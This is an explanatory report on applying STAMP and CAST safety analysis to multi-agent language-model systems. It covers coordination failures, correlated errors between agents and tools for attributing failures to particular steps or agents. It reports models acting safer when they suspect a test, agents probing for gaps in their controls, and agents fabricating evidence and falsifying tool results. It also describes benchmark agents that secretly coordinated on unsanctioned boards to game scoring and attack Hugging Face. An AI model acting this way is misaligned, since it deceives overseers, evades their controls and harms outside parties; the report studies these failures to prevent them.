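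A model can also look safer because it suspects it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never completed an attack in the wider tests, whereas Mythos 5 attempted the final stage in 60% of runs. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to better alignment. As models get better at recognising tests, reruns may become less useful to CAST investigators.

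### Can STAMP represent a controller with the wrong aims?

Leveson's first condition for effective control is that the controller has the right goal, so STAMP can represent a controller with the wrong one. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere. They mostly attribute this to a flaw in the human's process model, because people assumed the AI had the goals they intended. This usefully leads the analyst to ask which tests could have revealed the difference between the intended and actual goals. They do not try to solve the alignment problem, and they leave open whether their framework would work for systems far more capable than people.

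The usual way of doing CAST is more of an obstacle than the theory behind it. Asking why an action made sense helps prevent hindsight bias when the controller is an operator trying to do the job properly. With an LLM agent, the same question can hide a wrong goal, because an analyst can make almost any action look reasonable by assuming the agent held a suitable false belief. The CAST table for the refund run had columns for the process model and the missing feedback but none for the goal the agent pursued, so it could describe only a misinformed controller.

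Rerunning the reviewer with the policy's date, and then also with an instruction to check it, can help fill in the missing column. If the date alone stops the approval, the reviewer was misinformed. If the reviewer also needs the instruction, it had not been assigned the check. If it still approves but says, when asked, that the policy has expired, more information is unlikely to help, and the engineers should look at what its training rewarded.

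Mythos 5 falls somewhere between these cases. It usually obeyed a direct prohibition, so its aims were not simply opposed to those of the people running the test, but it gave too little weight to harm it could recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Their evidence is indirect because they had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which did, could not find a single root cause.

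Some repairs work whatever the agent's aims are. The limit in the payment tool is one, provided that the agents cannot change the tool or the records it relies on. AISI (2026) similarly concludes from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The *Incident Report* describes tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. An analyst could find those weaknesses with ordinary STAMP questions, without first determining the model's aims.

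An agent that looks for ways around its controls is harder to plan for. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the wider tests, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not the harm or the limits of its task. An STPA team can write a scenario for every gap it thinks of, but a capable agent with the wrong aims may find a gap the team missed.

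## What changes when agents share control or build their own control structure?

The refund pipeline passes a request from one agent to the next, and only the payment tool can move money. In other pipelines, several agents edit the same code, book from the same calendar or spend from the same budget, so whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others do. Leveson lists poor coordination among controllers as a cause of accidents, and the 2002 mid-air collision over Germany is an example. But two of her doctoral students found that the standard methods gave analysts little guidance on looking for poor coordination, and each wrote an extension.

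### Gaps, overlaps and conflicting orders

Suppose the refund company adds two agents to deal with damaged goods. A returns agent processes returned parcels, and a complaints agent answers customers' messages. Either agent can refund the customer or send a replacement, and the customer should get exactly one of these.

If each agent leaves the case to the other, there is a gap, and the customer gets nothing. If both act, there is an overlap, and the company pays twice. The agents can also give conflicting orders, as when one tells the warehouse to ship a replacement and the other tells it to cancel. Inconsistent process models often cause these problems. For example, the returns agent's input may show the case as closed while the complaints agent's input shows a customer who is still waiting.

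### Two extensions of STPA

Johnson's 2017 thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, introduced STPA-Coordination and a matching version of CAST. They give the analyst four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination to check, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. For the two refund agents, an analyst would ask whether it is clear who decides, whether each agent can find out what the other has done and predict what it will do, and whether both mean the same thing by "resolved".

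Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination is more than communication. Agents can exchange many messages without settling who will act. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they applied STPA-Coordination to a course for drone operators in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*. The operators took turns in two roles, and around the changeovers they sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague. Language-model agents face the same ambiguity when both kinds of message reach them as plain text.

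The other extension starts from combinations of actions, whereas ordinary STPA examines one controller and one action at a time. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) ask what happens when each controller in a team does or does not take each available action. With n controllers and m actions there are 2^(n×m) combinations, so two agents and two actions give 2⁴ = 16. The table sorts these 16 combinations for the returns agent and the complaints agent.

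| What the agents do | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent acts | 1 | Unsafe: the customer gets nothing |
| One agent gives one remedy | 4 | Safe |
| One agent gives both remedies, the other none | 2 | Unsafe: the company pays twice |
| Each agent gives one remedy | 4 | Unsafe: the company pays twice |
| The agents give three or four remedies between them | 5 | Unsafe: the company pays three or four times |

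Twelve of the combinations are unsafe. In seven of these, at least one agent gives both remedies, so an analyst could find the problem by examining that agent alone. In the other five, each agent's behaviour would have been safe if the other had behaved differently. An analyst using ordinary STPA could still find these five by writing, for example, "the returns agent pays a refund when the complaints agent has already sent a replacement", but would have to remember to consider the other agent.

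Kopeikin and colleagues also list eight orderings, in which one controller starts or stops an action before the other starts or stops a different one. Suppose the complaints agent has started sending a replacement and the customer then asks for a refund instead. It would be unsafe for the returns agent to start the refund before the complaints agent stops the shipment.

The analyst then has to explain how an unsafe combination could arise. Perhaps both agents check the order record at the same time, find no remedy, and each issue one. Both process models were correct at the time of the check, so an instruction to check the record would not help. If each agent were told to hold back whenever the other might be handling the case, neither would act. A better repair is to give one agent sole authority over remedies, or to have ordinary code let an agent reserve an order before acting on it. The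 reservation should expire so that an agent that crashes doesn't prevent the customer from getting a remedy.

Both methods take a lot of work. Nine agents with two actions each have 262,144 combinations, although Kopeikin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that manages the growth in combinations and automates part of the search. Pennington and colleagues needed 54 hours to enter one STPA-Coordination analysis into modelling software. The analysis covered a drone that flies alongside a crewed aircraft.

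The evidence that the extra work is worthwhile is promising but limited. In his 2024 thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same aircraft system had missed. Johnson reported similar benefits over the official investigations of a 2003 incident in which a Patriot missile hit friendly forces. Both researchers tested their own methods, on military or aerospace systems without language models.

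### A reviewer that makes the same mistakes

In the refund run, the calculation agent and the reviewer could fail together because both lacked the policy's date. Agents can also fail together because they run on the same model. What matters is how often the reviewer misses the errors that the first agent really makes:

P(bad result) = P(first agent errs) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the first agent erred)

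Suppose the first agent errs in 10% of cases. The reviewer catches 90% of the errors that engineers plant to test it, but only 40% of the first agent's own errors, because both agents tend to misjudge the same cases. Then 6% of results will still be wrong after review, not the 1% that engineers would expect from the test. Engineers should therefore test a reviewer on real errors from the agent it reviews.

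*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes two ways agents can come to agree on something false. Agents that share a model, training or prompts can make the same mistake separately. They can also talk one another into a mistake, because developers train language models to be agreeable and agents in a discussion tend to move toward the apparent majority.

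For the first of these, Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two copies of one model might agree even more often. An engineer can't work out from this figure alone how often a reviewer will miss an error, because it covers only cases in which both models were wrong. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance if the questions had few possible answers.

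Reid and colleagues recommend having agents on different models check one another, but they also describe a case in which this was not enough. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

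In Leveson's terms, the agents corrupted their own feedback. Each checked its belief against the shared files, as a careful controller should, but another agent had put the evidence there. A reviewer running on a different model would have found the same file. It would have needed a source the other agents could not write to, or at least a record of who had created the file and what it was based on.

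Similar reasoning is also a problem when agents need to do different things. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated groups of 50 GPT agents that each chose a road. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Each agent seems to have planned around what the others would do without allowing for them making the same plan. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all end up on one road.

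Small differences between agents' inputs can help them spread out their requests. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent was given a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine agents in a group were given the same number. Across all the groups, agents chose the most popular option almost equally often whether their numbers differed or matched. The different numbers changed only how those choices were spread among the groups. Giving agents different numbers also worked with Gemini, but agents using Haiku made the same choice whatever number they had.

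### Changing the structure and keeping the agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned in a Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe. In the November 2026 study *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this directly by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team on the same model. They then changed how the team was organised and measured whether its behaviour returned to that of the single agent.

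In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested each program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases. The business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals, because one that stayed within budget could treat only 14 of the 100 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

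The team's project manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most arrangements about 30 times on each of five Claude models and measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 percentage points below the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

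#### Who checked the whole program?

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for when each person in a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any discovered that it would harm patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. On Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents that found a problem sometimes treated it as another agent's responsibility because it was outside their own part.

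The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team these three behaviours could explain. They measured the gain in safety score with and without holding the three behaviours constant. If the gain shrinks when they are held constant, the behaviours account for the amount lost. The table shows the sepsis results for all five models together.

| Arrangement compared with the basic team | Gain in safety score | Gain with the three behaviours held constant | Share explained |
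|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| Group chat for the team | 12.5 points | 3.2 points | 74% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. The specification set out the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. The specification did not make agents test the program more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part.

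The lead and the specification together were the most reliable repair, while a lead alone was less consistent. Teams with both returned to the single agent's level on the sepsis task on every model. On the recommender, they came within a few points of it on every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. Similar measures also helped teams on Opus 4.1 in a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals.

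Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem it saw did not reliably close it either. So when an analyst finds that "nobody checked the policy date" in the refund run, it would probably be better to give one agent the duty and the necessary access than to add a reminder to every prompt.

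#### How strong is the test?

The evidence that structure matters is stronger than the evidence for why it matters. Srinivasan and colleagues changed the team's organisation while keeping the model and task the same, and found experimentally that naming a lead improved results. But the lead's instructions also mention safety, which might have helped by itself. To allow for this, they included the results of a single agent with extra safety instructions in the target range for the teams.

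The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is less direct. The researchers did not control whether agents tested or fixed the program, and something else could have affected both those behaviours and the score. The model that read the transcripts also had the final result of each run, so hindsight may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

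The safety score is also limited, because a program that treated every patient would score 100% but cost far too much. Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's compromise as the right one, and a hospital might disagree. The experiment shows that a team's organisation can change how it balances two goals, but it doesn't show which balance is best. It used only Claude models, so teams using other models may respond differently.

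A step-level analyst would struggle to assign blame in the basic team's runs, because each coder may have finished its part as instructed and the harm comes from the combination. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and think investigators can attribute such a failure only to the participating agents together. A CAST analyst could be more specific by writing that no controller was responsible for testing the complete program. The experiment supports that kind of finding, because assigning this responsibility raised the score.

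### Agents that work for different people

The agents on a software team share a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same resource. They compared these agents with a single coordinator that served every user, using 77 scenarios across four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group bookings and a queue of software changes. The coordinator did better overall in all four.

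Both gaps and overlaps in control appeared. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of total output would have hidden the harm to individual users. In the clinic, when patient details arrived over several calls, Claude Opus 5 teams often failed to book urgent patients in time. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end.

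Adding a team lead helped with the computing budget. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight agents even beat the coordinator. But in the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they all had the release manager's priorities. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A missing rule can therefore matter as much as a missing controller, and an analyst who always recommended a lead would sometimes add an unnecessary agent.

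### When the real structure is not the designed one

In the cases so far, somebody decided how the agents fit together. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

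Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark. They used the board to look for ways to get a passing score anyway, and that search led to the attack. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored them.

The agents on the board soon organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents divided these assignments and passed parts on. Some recruited agents that had little chance of success, persuading them to risk their own tasks for experiments that might help the others. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work, but conflicts still occurred.

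These are control actions in Leveson's sense. The agents had a goal, ways to pursue it and feedback about the results, but they enforced constraints that protected their own shared tools and not the people outside. Clear leadership makes a group better at whatever its leader is trying to achieve. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, giving one agent responsibility for the whole made a team safer, but here unappointed coordinators helped hundreds of agents do harm together.

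### What would a CAST analyst draw?

In CAST, the analyst models the control structure that existed at the time of the accident. This case had several, so the analyst has to record when each one was in place.

| Time | Control structure |
|---|---|
| As designed | Each agent works alone under OpenAI's software, with no links to other agents |
| Evening of 8 July | Dozens of agents exchange questions and answers as equals |
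| 9 and 10 July | A coordinator directs several projects, and other agents delegate further |
| 11 July | New coordinators emerge, and about 700 agents take part in the attack |
| 12 and 13 July | The attack's main coordinators have gone because their runs ended, and activity falls |

The most useful findings come from comparing a drawing of the designed control structure with one of the structure on 11 July. The designed structure has no path from one agent to another, so an analyst could not explain the attack from it alone. The 11 July structure does not show how it arose. OpenAI had a safety constraint that agents must not communicate, but they could leave messages through a shared software service. The analyst should ask what was supposed to enforce the constraint and what feedback would have shown that it had failed.

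The first drawing should probably date from well before July, because OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. An analyst would want to know who could have noticed those boards, whether anybody did, and who had the authority to stop further runs. METR's report is good evidence about the agents' side of the control structure, but it contains little about the company's side and does not answer these questions, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its plans to fix them.

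Even the starting point would be hard to identify with step-level blame. The obvious candidate is the message one agent posted to open the main board, but preventing it might only have moved the conversation elsewhere, because another agent had started a different board about five hours earlier.

Reconstructing the agents' organisation was also hard. No single agent's trace contained it, so the investigators had to combine about 1,300 transcripts with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They relied heavily on AI models to read this material and describe those models as often unreliable. For some time the investigators mistook the leading coordinator's name for that of a project phase. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were only small tests. An investigator who treats the trace as a neutral record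 could therefore draw the wrong structure.

An STPA team might have anticipated some of this. Kopeikin and colleagues' list of team dynamics includes controllers that join or leave, gain or lose contact with one another, and change their place in the hierarchy. All three happened in July. They developed the list for teams that engineers want to build, but an analyst can also apply it to agents that are supposed to be separate, by checking whether one agent could leave something in each shared resource for another to read.

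Engineers then need to check their drawing of the control structure regularly against the running system. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies record how information flows among their agents and show it to the people in charge as a network. A new link between two isolated agents would then serve as a warning before anyone had read the messages. But the network covers only the channels that engineers thought to record, and the agents in July used more than one board.

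## When is naming a step the better tool?

Naming a step works best when somebody has to act on one particular run or agent. A CAST investigation takes at least hours, while software meant to rescue a failed run needs an answer within seconds or minutes. The table lists five uses for a named step and what a control-structure analysis would supply instead.

| Purpose | What a named step supplies | What a control-structure analysis supplies |
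|---|---|---|
| Rescuing a run automatically | A place to make a change and resume | A change that protects later runs |
| Training a model | A wrong action paired with a better one | A reason to leave some failures out of the training data |
| Sorting thousands of cheap failures | A quick label for each one | An explanation of a whole group of similar failures |
| Stopping a compromised agent | The agent to disconnect | The permissions that let one agent do so much harm |
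| Assigning liability | Evidence of who did what | The duties of managers and engineers as well as agents |

### Rescuing a failed run

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, repair runs by single agents. For each step before the final answer, a language model proposes three small corrections. The method carries each correction through the later steps and checks whether the run would now succeed. Each step gets a causal responsibility score (CRS):

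CRS(step) = 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise

CausalFlow rescued 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), with rates ranging from 21.9% on hard web-search questions to 52.4% on school arithmetic. A deployed system would probably do worse, because the model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. When the researchers hid the answer, the share of corrections that worked on the web-search questions fell from 62.6% to 41.4%. CausalFlow reran the corrected work only on programming tasks, while a language model predicted the outcome on the other three benchmarks.

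On the programming tasks, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole program rescued 80.3% of failures, while CausalFlow, which names a step, rescued 41.2%. CausalFlow made smaller changes, which matters more to a developer who wants to understand the error than to one who just wants a working program.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a run of a multi-agent pipeline into attempts, starting a new one wherever the orchestrator makes a new plan. For each attempt, a language model guesses which step went wrong and rewrites either the plan or one of the orchestrator's messages. The pipeline then continues from that point three times, and the guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the continuations succeed.

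With DoVer's edits, 17.6% of the continued runs succeeded on tasks from the Who&When benchmark, 27.5% on an easier set of assistant tasks, and 49.0% on mathematics problems. On 26 of the Who&When failures, the researchers also tried two methods that criticise the final answer instead of going back to an earlier step, but neither rescued any runs.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to name the agent and step behind a failure, then feeds that diagnosis into the next attempt. The researchers built a training set of more than 2,000 failed runs in which they knew the decisive error. For real failures, a language model with access to the right answer corrected one step at a time, starting from the beginning, until a correction rescued the run. The researchers also corrupted steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. During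 training, the model received partial credit for near misses.

Three multi-agent systems then received the model's written diagnoses over three rounds of problem solving, and their performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%. Feedback from CRITIC, an older method run on the much larger GPT-4.1, lowered one system's score by 5.5%.

None of these experiments shows that fixing one task helps with a different one. CausalFlow and DoVer change a single run and leave the agent's instructions, tools and checks as they were. AgenTracer's gains come from repeated rounds of problem solving. Its ability to diagnose carries over to other systems, since it also helped MaAS, which was not in its training data, but it still has to diagnose each new failure separately.

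### Did the repair work, or was the second try lucky?

A language model can fail once and succeed on the next try without any repair. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Repair or Resample?*, using 536 failures from three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Their software restarts a system and replays the recorded model and tool responses up to the step chosen for a change, then lets the system continue live. Everything before the change therefore matches the failed run.

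| Repair | Attempts allowed | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restart with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart with no advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

Restarting without advice worked better than restarting with it, so the rescues in those three rows were probably due more to chance than to the feedback. Successful runs were unstable too. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once. One restart reached an accepted answer without solving the original problem. The system was asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, never found the weather records, and guessed 30% from general patterns.

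Intervening at a suspicious step rescued about three times as many runs as the best restart method, with one attempt instead of three. This is good evidence that knowing where to intervene helps. Part of the gain may come from the advice the system also received, which was suited to the type of error. Interventions at a random step or the last step did not include this advice.

The suspicious-step method also resembles a control in Leveson's sense. It checks each step as the system completes it and interrupts the run if something looks wrong, so a company could leave it on to protect later runs. But Luan and colleagues tested the repair only on failed runs, so the results don't show how often it would disrupt a run that was going well.

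### Does a one-step fix mean the failure was local?

Bonagiri and colleagues find that only one to three steps have a CRS of 1 in a large fraction of failed runs, and conclude from this that many agent failures are "localized rather than systemic".

Their follow-up figures for arithmetic don't fit this claim well. In a test with five proposed corrections per step, 100 failed runs contained 615 steps at which at least two corrections worked, or about six steps per run. If changing any of six steps would rescue a run, there is little reason to locate the failure at one of them. The other three benchmarks averaged about one such step per run, which fits the claim better. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same multi-agent run.

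The inference would be weak even if every failed run had exactly one such step, because calling a failure local is also a prediction about other runs, and correcting the step shows only what would have changed this one. In the refund run, for example, correcting step 2 would leave the old policy at the top of the search index, so the next customer who asked for a refund on day 20 would probably get one.

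Almost any wrong answer can be reversed in one step by replacing it with the right one. Bonagiri and colleagues avoid this trivial case by leaving out the final step and preferring small corrections. This makes their test more informative about the run, but it still can't show whether the cause remains in the system.

When Luan and colleagues restarted failed tasks with nothing changed, the same kind of failure occurred at the corresponding point in 68.0% of reruns. For 41.4% of the failures, it happened in all three reruns. A developer who rescues a run like this without fixing the underlying problem is likely to see it again.

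A more direct test is to rerun the original task several times without the correction, then try similar tasks. Correcting the one run may be enough if the error almost never returns, but if it keeps returning, the developer needs to make a change that carries over to later runs.

### Training on corrected steps

A model can learn more from a corrected step than from being told that a 50-step run failed. CausalFlow therefore saves each wrong step with its successful correction for developers to use in training, but Bonagiri and colleagues have not tested whether a model trained on such pairs does better on new tasks. AgenTracer's training improves the model that diagnoses failures, not the agents that make the mistakes.

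The refund run shows how such training could go wrong. The saved pair would contain the 30-day policy as the wrong result and the 14-day policy as the right one. A model trained on it might learn to look for the latest version, which would be useful, or might just learn to prefer 14 days. In the second case, it would make a new mistake when the company next changed its refund policy.

A control-structure analysis could show which training pairs to discard, though it would not supply any. The lookup agent had two genuine policies and no instruction to compare their dates, so engineers should review this failure before anyone trains on it. Step labels make better training data when the agent had good information, clear instructions and working tools, and still made the wrong choice.

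### From many failed steps to one repair

Step labels are cheap enough for a company to apply to thousands of failures a month. CausalFlow cost roughly 5 to 15 cents per successful repair. Bonagiri and colleagues also grouped the responsible steps by the skill involved, such as converting units in arithmetic or wording a search query. If hundreds of failures fall into one group, a developer knows where a fuller investigation is likely to be useful.

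*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, which turns such groups into changes to the harness. HarnessFix names the responsible steps in each failed run and traces them to the code, prompts or tool descriptions that shaped them. It then merges similar diagnoses into one flaw and writes a repair. It keeps the repair only if it reduces the problem on a separate set of tasks without breaking too many that worked before.

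In one HarnessFix example, an agent tried to request $54 through a payment app but left out the recipient's email address. The request had no effect, but the software hid the error and the harness let the agent declare the task complete. Readers might disagree about whether to blame the faulty request or the decision to finish. HarnessFix's repair shows the agent the error and requires evidence that the payment request exists before the task can end. That check would also catch a request that failed for some other reason.

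Chen and colleagues tested the repaired harnesses on tasks they had not used to find or choose the repairs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-5 mini. GEPA revises an agent's prompts, while Meta-Harness rewrites harness code using earlier versions, their scores and their traces.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original | GEPA | Meta-Harness | HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
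| GAIA | 60 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 100 | 45.3% | 46.7% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | 90 | 36.7% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34 | 17.6% | 19.6% | 23.5% | 26.5% |

These gains carry over to new tasks, unlike those from rescuing a run. They also suggest that changing the harness helps more than changing the prompts alone. HarnessFix's lead over Meta-Harness is small, only about one task on Terminal-Bench, so the added value of diagnosing individual steps is less certain.

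#### Has anyone compared the two kinds of fix?

No published experiment appears to compare step-level fixes with control-structure fixes on the same failures. HarnessFix, by Chen and colleagues, comes closest, but it uses step-level blame to find its structural repairs, so it combines the two approaches. GEPA revises prompts for the whole benchmark instead of correcting a blamed step, so it does not fairly represent step-level repair. None of the methods in the table covers people outside the software, such as the refund manager.

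A small example from DoVer shows why a comparison would be useful. In one run, DoVer's edit told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits could solve three cases they had previously left unresolved. Rewriting the message was not enough without the tool, which also remains available for later tasks.

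Structural repairs can also be lost. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) describes another method for improving harnesses, in which one version repaired a task in round 31 but later lost the repair as other changes accumulated. The software did not rerun that task for more than ten rounds after the loss. Tracking recurring weaknesses instead of individual tasks made such losses easier to notice, because there were at most 35 weaknesses but 75 tasks.

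### Finding a compromised agent

Suppose an attacker takes over the lookup agent and makes it return a forged policy with a 90-day limit. The company needs to know which agent to disconnect before it pays more refunds, so it can't wait for a control-structure analysis. That analysis could later explain why the payment tool relied on whatever policy the agents supplied and who could have stopped it.

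A log may not identify the right agent if an attacker can change it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) has every agent sign its messages and list the earlier messages it acted on. It seals the messages in batches so that later changes are detectable. In simulations, forged entries in an unsigned log framed an innocent agent in all 450 tests. With the signed record, the same forgeries did not change the verdict.

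An attacker who controls a real agent can still implicate an innocent one without forging anything. The attacker's agent can be set to do harm only when another agent sends it a routine message, which makes that message a genuine cause of the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks by agents with valid keys. The attacker always succeeded in making an innocent agent a cause, but Audita never found that agent culpable and always named the attacker.

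These results assume that nobody steals a signing key and that the agents communicate only through the recorded channel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used unsanctioned message boards, so a record of approved channels would have missed much of their coordination.

### Sharing out responsibility

Audita's second part is designed for disputes among vendors, operators, insurers and regulators. It rejects the idea that every accident has one culprit. First, it discards messages whose effects never reached the harm. Then it looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages whose change would have prevented the harm, and checks them by replaying the incident. Each message in such a set gets a score:

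ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages in the set, and |W| is the number of other messages that the test must hold fixed. An agent's score is the highest score among its messages. The scores need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a total.

In the variant of the refund run where the calculation agent also misreads the purchase date, correcting only its message or only the lookup agent's would not prevent the payment if later agents repeat the mistakes. The two messages therefore form a set, so |X| is 2, |W| is 0, and both agents score 1/2. The reviewer and the orchestrator each score 1, because either could have stopped the payment alone.

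A high score doesn't make an agent culpable. Audita borrows four questions from the law of negligence: whether the agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach contributed to the harm, and how serious the harm was. If the duties are those in the CAST table, only the calculation agent is culpable in this variant, because it failed to apply the policy to the real order date. In the original refund run, no agent broke a duty, so Audita would report a loss without a culprit. A CAST investigator would then ask why no agent or person had a duty to check the policy's date.

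Audita has an advantage over ordinary attribution because it can return a result that blames no agent. In simulated accidents for which no agent was responsible, language-model judges named an agent every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita did not blame an agent in any of 300 such cases.

Du and Chen also tested Audita on mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, so a single label would have left one of them out. Audita's responsibility scores had an average error of 0.159, against 0.589 for a language-model judge's. But this comparison favours Audita, because the true scores came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. On the original Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, a reduced version identified the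 right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the judge's range of 41.3% to 51.1%.

The verdict also depends heavily on the list of duties. When the researchers kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. A company that writes its own list could therefore protect itself by leaving out duties it might fail to meet.

Du and Chen say they designed Audita to "feed, not replace" the blame-free practice of CAST. The same signed record can support both kinds of investigation. It would give a CAST investigator a reliable account of what the agents did, but it would include the refund manager's January decision only if the company had recorded it.

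### Does a blame-free account let people escape responsibility?

Leveson argues that a search for culprits gets in the way of preventing the next accident. Developers and operators could use this argument to avoid blame. A company that wrongly refused refunds could tell its customers that "the control structure was inadequate", even though people designed and ran that structure. Philosophers have long discussed a "responsibility gap", in which a learning system causes harm and nobody seems answerable for it.

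CAST makes it harder for people to avoid responsibility than this suggests, because it records each controller's duties and unsafe actions. For the refund run, it records that the refund manager left the old policy in the index and that the engineers did not add a date check, both of which the label "lookup agent, step 2" omits. Similarly, when Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool, they treated the on-call engineer as a controller alongside the language model.

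A CAST table can show that the manager's action was unsafe, but it doesn't establish whether a reasonable manager would have acted differently or how much the company owes, and a court may need to decide both. A company investigating itself may also describe its own decisions too kindly, so when the harm is serious, someone outside the company should at least review the analysis.

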